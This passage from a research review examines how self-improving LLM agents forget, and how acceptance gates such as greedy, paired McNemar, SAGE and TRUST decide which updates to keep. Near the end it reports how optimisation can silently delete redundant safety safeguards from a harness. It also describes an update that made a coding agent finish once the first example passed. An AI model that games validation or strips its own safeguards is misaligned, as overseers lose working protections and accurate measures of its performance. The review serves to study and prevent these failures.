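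AppWorld's test tasks were new to the agent, so those scores are only indirect evidence about retention. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested retention directly in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, from a test environment based on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual patterns. The model received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles using these lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

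To find the cause, the researchers gave the model the same puzzles in the same order and varied only what an update could do.

| Permitted update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without editing any | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

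In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' results, banning rewriting recovered 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well recovered another 20. This casts doubt on their claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. A flawed lesson seems to distort later ones even if it isn't rewritten.

ACE's itemised entries are only a partial remedy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested ACE and six other memory systems, and the performance of each fell below its own peak in at least one setting. Keeping raw records avoids the problem for a while, but the records grow without limit and are harder to apply to new situations.

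### One mechanism or several

Yu and colleagues argue that a single mechanism explains forgetting in all four components: updates made for new tasks damage structures that the old tasks relied on. The result with the 19 puzzles does not fit this account, because the old and new tasks were identical and no new task could have interfered. An agent at a minimum for those puzzles has a gradient of zero, so Proposition 1 predicts no forgetting. The model nevertheless could no longer solve nine of them, because its lessons had become too general or had merged unrelated types of problem.

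Microsoft's Sico Team offers a different explanation in *Agentic Evolution* (2026), a survey of about 300 papers. The team classifies agents by which component changes (the substrate) and by how experience becomes a lasting change (the consolidation pathway). It concludes that failures "track the pathway rather than the substrate".

The memory experiments support the first half of this claim. With the component held constant, changing the update method moved accuracy from 43.2% to 76.6%. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites an analysis with a similar finding, that the main kind of forgetting depends on whether the language model only recalls entries or can also replace and delete them. The second half has less support here because none of these trials applied one update method to several components. Yu and colleagues' own tests hint at it, since skills and memory are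 different components and both lost useful entries through deletion.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If new tasks are the problem, keeping their lessons separate from the old ones helps. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate notes for each family of tasks and moves a rule into the shared notes only when evidence across families supports it. Separation would not have helped with the 19 puzzles, where the agent needed a less destructive way of updating. An agent that meets new kinds of work and also keeps rewriting its notes probably needs both remedies.

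All these methods depend on knowing which attempts succeeded. *Agentic Evolution* finds the strongest results for autonomous agents where a fixed, independent check can verify their work, and warns that an agent's own judgements can make it worse over time. In tests on labelling terms in financial filings, ACE raised a model's score from 70.7% to 76.7% when it received the correct answers as it went along, but lowered it to 67.3% when it did not. CPE's protection for memory also relies on the agent's own verification, so a wrong lesson that keeps passing those checks could become as hard to remove as a correct one.

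## Trials of tests that each update must pass

An acceptance gate controls which of an optimiser's updates the agent keeps, but not how the optimiser writes them. It can therefore protect old tasks even when the optimiser is not designed to, provided the gate's test includes those tasks.

### The greedy gate

Most self-evolving agents use a greedy gate, which keeps an update if it raises the average score on a set of validation tasks. *PACE* (2026) calls this rule "near-universal" and proposes a stricter test.

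One fault of the greedy gate is that it checks only the average score, so it accepts an update that fixes six tasks and breaks three, no matter which three.

The other fault is that picking the update with the best of many noisy scores tends to pick one that scored well by luck. Suppose an agent solves each of 50 validation tasks with probability 0.7, and an optimiser writes four updates that make no difference. Each score typically misses 70% by about 6.5 points, and the best of the four is about 6.7 points too high on average. With 16 such updates, the best is about 11.5 points too high on average.

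Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested small language models that rewrote their own instructions. When a greedy gate used the same 16 tasks throughout, the final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe an update that shows both faults. The update was an instruction to a coding agent to finish once its program would pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose and two fell, so the average rose from 60.5% to 64.5% and the greedy gate accepted the update. On 300 test problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of these problems was to find the fewest and the most days off in a Martian year of a given length. The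 updated agent's program ignored the incomplete week at the end of the year when it calculated the maximum. The first example was a year of exactly two weeks, so it did not expose the error.

### Counting gains and losses on the same tasks

A paired gate compares the old and new versions task by task. It ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail, because these do not show which version is better. If the update made no real difference, each remaining task would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. For $w$ gains and $\ell$ losses, with $m = w + \ell$, the one-sided exact McNemar test gives the probability of at least $w$ gains by chance:

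$$p = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{k=w}^{m}\binom{m}{k}.$$

An update with six gains and three losses has $p = 130/512$, or about 0.25, so a gate that requires $p$ below 0.05 rejects it, although the greedy gate would accept it. An update with five gains and no losses has $p = 1/32$, or about 0.03, so it passes.

An update with twenty gains and five losses still passes the test ($p = 0.002$), although five previously solved tasks now fail. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a limit on the share of solved tasks that an update may break, and an option to count each loss as more than one gain. If a loss counts double, more than two-thirds of the changes must be gains. Five gains and no losses are then too little evidence ($p = 0.13$), but eight gains and no losses are enough ($p = 0.04$).

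SAGE replaced the greedy gate in SkillOpt, the method that edits a skill document, and left the rest unchanged. Across five benchmarks and four models, it lowered the regression rate, the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks, in 19 of 20 settings and equalled the greedy gate in the other. On LiveMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions, the rate fell from 36.5% to zero with DeepSeek-V4, and the final score rose from 34.2 to 48.8. Final scores rose by an average of 8.7 points across all settings. A version that compared tasks in pairs but skipped the significance test achieved 6.2 of those points, so most of the benefit came from counting losses.

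A gate that rejected every edit would also have a regression rate of zero. Wang, Xia and colleagues report neither the agents' starting scores nor the number of accepted edits, so part of SAGE's lead may come from accepting few edits while the greedy gate accepted harmful ones.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, however, neither of two stricter rules beat the greedy gate over whole runs. They suggest that a version that wins by luck keeps its inflated score on the reused tasks. Later updates would then have to beat that score, making the greedy gate stricter even though its rule hasn't changed. A better gate probably also helps more when the greedy one does more damage, since SAGE helped most on the benchmarks where the greedy gate had broken the most tasks.

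### When accepted updates help on average

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, give a condition for a gate to improve an agent on average. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of proposed updates is beneficial, with an average gain of $G$, and that the others cause an average loss of $L$. The gate accepts a share $\alpha$ of the beneficial updates and a share $\beta$ of the harmful ones. The agent improves on average exactly when

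$$\pi\alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L.$$

If 30% of proposed updates are beneficial ($\pi = 0.3$), a gate that accepts 80% of beneficial updates ($\alpha = 0.8$) and 40% of harmful ones ($\beta = 0.4$) will accept 24 beneficial and 28 harmful updates out of every 100 proposals. When each harmful update loses as much as each beneficial one gains, the agent gets worse, even though the gate is twice as likely to accept a good update as a bad one. A value of 0.3 for $\pi$ is not too pessimistic, since only 4% to 39% of proposals after the first rewrite were improvements in Hu and Tang's runs.

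A second test with the same error rates can reverse the result. If the two tests err independently and an update must pass both, $\beta$ falls to 0.16 and $\alpha$ to 0.64. The gate then accepts about 19 beneficial updates and 11 harmful ones. If both tests make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, private tests alone led to the same 324 decisions as a gate that also used public tests and consistency checks.

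### Limiting where an update applies

An update that passes a sound test can still harm performance on tasks the test doesn't cover. Cheng and colleagues studied an agent that repaired programs with nine families of errors, such as errors at the boundaries of a range or in the order of a list. Over 12 rounds, a language model proposed short written skills based on the agent's repairs. A gate accepted a skill only if it produced a reliable gain on the current family and no appreciable loss on earlier ones.

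In each of eight runs, the gate accepted a skill for boundary errors in the first round, when there were no earlier families to check, and accepted nothing afterwards. The skill raised the score for boundary errors by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent applied it to every program. The score of the worst-affected family fell by 0.46, and six of the eight updates lowered the overall score.

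The researchers then kept the same skills and recorded repairs, but counted each skill's effect only on boundary errors. The average score over the run rose from 0.713 to 0.816, compared with 0.775 for an agent that never updated. None of the eight updates was now harmful.

In 27 further runs with the families in varied orders, separate skills for each family scored 0.848, compared with 0.785 for one shared skill and 0.793 for no updates. The gate accepted 63 family skills, and none lowered the next overall score. However, all 63 were the first skill for their family, because the gate never accepted a replacement. The trial therefore shows that separate storage prevents interference between families, but it provides little evidence on whether the gate would protect a good skill from a bad revision.

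Separate storage also depends on recognising which family a task belongs to. The agent received the correct family label for each task. When a classifier had to infer the label, the score fell to 0.810 and eight of 46 accepted updates were harmful. With GPT-OSS-120B, which already scored 0.909 without updates, the gate accepted only two skills across all 27 runs and brought no clear gain.

When skills were separate, a looser gate that used only average scores on public tests did better than the strict one. It scored 0.884, although 11 of its 287 accepted updates were harmful. With one shared skill, it did worse, scoring 0.744 against the strict gate's 0.785. This supports the advice in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) to set a gate's strictness by an update's "blast radius", meaning how much of the agent's work the update can affect.

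### A guarantee over repeated rounds

The McNemar test limits the chance of error in one comparison, but an agent that updates itself for months makes many. Gao, Qi and Cui designed a gate called TRUST to control errors over a whole run. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true average score by at least a stated tolerance. In their main trial, the limit was 30%, the tolerance was 10 points and each run had 30 rounds.

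In each round, TRUST runs the old and new versions on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. It keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1, rises when the new version does better than expected under a 10-point loss, and falls when it does worse. If the update does cause a loss that large, the score's expected value never exceeds 1, so its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%.

TRUST accepts an update when the evidence reaches a threshold. Splitting the 30% evenly over 30 rounds gives a threshold of 100 at first, 50 after one accepted update and 33 after two. A language model adjusts each round's share according to how promising the update looks. If the model judges poorly, TRUST can miss good updates, but the guarantee still holds.

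The guarantee doesn't cover losses smaller than 10 points, and it protects only the average score, not the score on each type of job. It also holds only if reusing tasks makes a bad update look only slightly better than it is. With the trial's settings, this means that an update with a true average loss of 10 points must still show an average loss of at least 8 points on reused tasks.

Gao, Qi and Cui offer no way to check this assumption from data, and another of their experiments shows that reusing tasks can be badly misleading. A greedy gate used the same 20 tasks to write and to test updates. The score on those tasks rose by 24.4 points, but after ten rounds the score on new tasks was 2.2 points below its starting value. TRUST's pool is ten times larger, which should reduce the bias but may not remove it.

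The table averages the main results over three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of each combination.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improving updates accepted | Largest fall during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

TRUST almost eliminated setbacks, but its final gain was only 1.2 points above the greedy gate's, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six settings. TRUST also rejected about six in seven of the updates that would have helped. It still made a large gain because the researchers had given the starting agents obvious faults, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title on the page, so a few accepted repairs were enough. An agent without such faults would have smaller improvements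 to find, which strict gates reject more often.

Gao, Qi and Cui varied TRUST's tolerance for loss in only one setting, where it greatly affected the results. With no tolerance, TRUST accepted no updates in 30 rounds. With a tolerance of 15 points, 57.7% of the updates it accepted were not improvements.

### A two-phase trial of three optimisers

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested whether an agent keeps the gains from one phase of optimisation after a second. They used 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 in the first phase and added 10 more in the second. Every optimiser started with the same agent, built on GPT-5.5, and could run it 200 times in each phase.

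The tested version of GEPA rewrites only the prompt. A language model reads records of the agent's attempts, suggests changes and keeps those that raise the score. Meta-Harness edits the harness code. RELAI-VCL can edit any part of the harness, and during the search it rejects any candidate that improves on new tasks but fails tasks the agent already solved.

| Tasks and stage | No optimisation | GEPA | Meta-Harness | RELAI-VCL |
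|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 tasks, after phase 1 | 62.5% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 79.2% |
| All 22 tasks, before phase 2 | 56.8% | 54.5% | 68.2% | 72.7% |
| All 22 tasks, after phase 2 | 56.8% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| Average of the three stages | 58.7% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 76.4% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase and to 195 in the second. Much of the added text was lessons for individual benchmark tasks, including the exact path of a file that one web-server task needed. Such lessons can't help with a different task, and they may explain why GEPA's agent did no better than the original when the new tasks arrived.

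Meta-Harness had the opposite problem. Its first changes were general repairs that carried over well, but every candidate in the second phase was worse than the agent it already had, and the final agent still included one of them. Even a greedy gate could have prevented the fall from 68.2% to 59.1% by keeping the old version.

RELAI-VCL led at every stage, which Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi attribute to its rule against regressions. They work for RELAI.ai, which makes RELAI-VCL. Each agent attempted each task twice, for 44 attempts in total. RELAI-VCL finished with 34 successes and GEPA with 32, a difference that could easily be chance. Before phase 2, GEPA had one fewer success than the original agent.

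The optimisers differed in more than regression control. RELAI-VCL could edit prompts, tools, memory and code, while GEPA could change only the prompt, and Meta-Harness used a coding agent to write its changes. A fair test of the rule would compare RELAI-VCL with and without it. The published totals also do not show how many individual tasks each optimiser broke, so they are only indirect evidence about the Excel law.

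### Untested tasks and lost improvements

A gate protects only the behaviour its tests cover. *Small but Mighty* (2026) measured how many changes tests catch on Mini-SWE-Agent, the small coding harness from the forgetting experiments. The harness's own tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed how the code behaved. An automatically generated test suite rejected 59.9%, but also wrongly rejected 4.0% of harmless revisions. These tests take seconds and need no language model, so they are a useful first check, but even the generated suite missed about two in five of the behaviour changes.

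Safeguards are especially easy to lose in this way. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied harnesses with several protections against the same harm. While one protection still works, removing another causes no visible harm, so the gate judges the removal by task success alone. The harm may appear only later, such as when the owner switches to a weaker model that needs the missing protection.

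A significance test does not solve this, because removing a time-consuming safeguard can produce a real gain in task success. A larger set of test tasks can make the problem worse, because it allows smaller gains of this kind to be detected. Liu and Long had better results when they barred the optimiser from editing safety text, or tested the agent with each safeguard removed in turn. Their evidence comes from two simulated environments, and in most runs they proposed the deletions themselves. Still, an agent could pass every test of its old tasks under Excel while losing the safety that Endure requires.

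Strict gates can also reject real improvements and require more computation. In the same experiments, a paired gate with 40 tasks accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, while the greedy gate accepted it in 96%. More tasks would help the paired gate recognise such improvements, but each extra task requires running both versions again. In Cheng and colleagues' trial, the strict gate needed about 22,000 model requests, compared with about 5,300 when accepting every update.

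Many deployed agents have no suitable tests to run. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi point out that feedback from real use is often a single record of what the agent did, with incomplete information about what went wrong. Unlike a benchmark task, a conversation with a customer can't be restarted to compare an agent's old and new versions, because the customer may not respond the same way. Before a gate can protect such an agent, someone has to turn those records into repeatable tasks that a checker can score.
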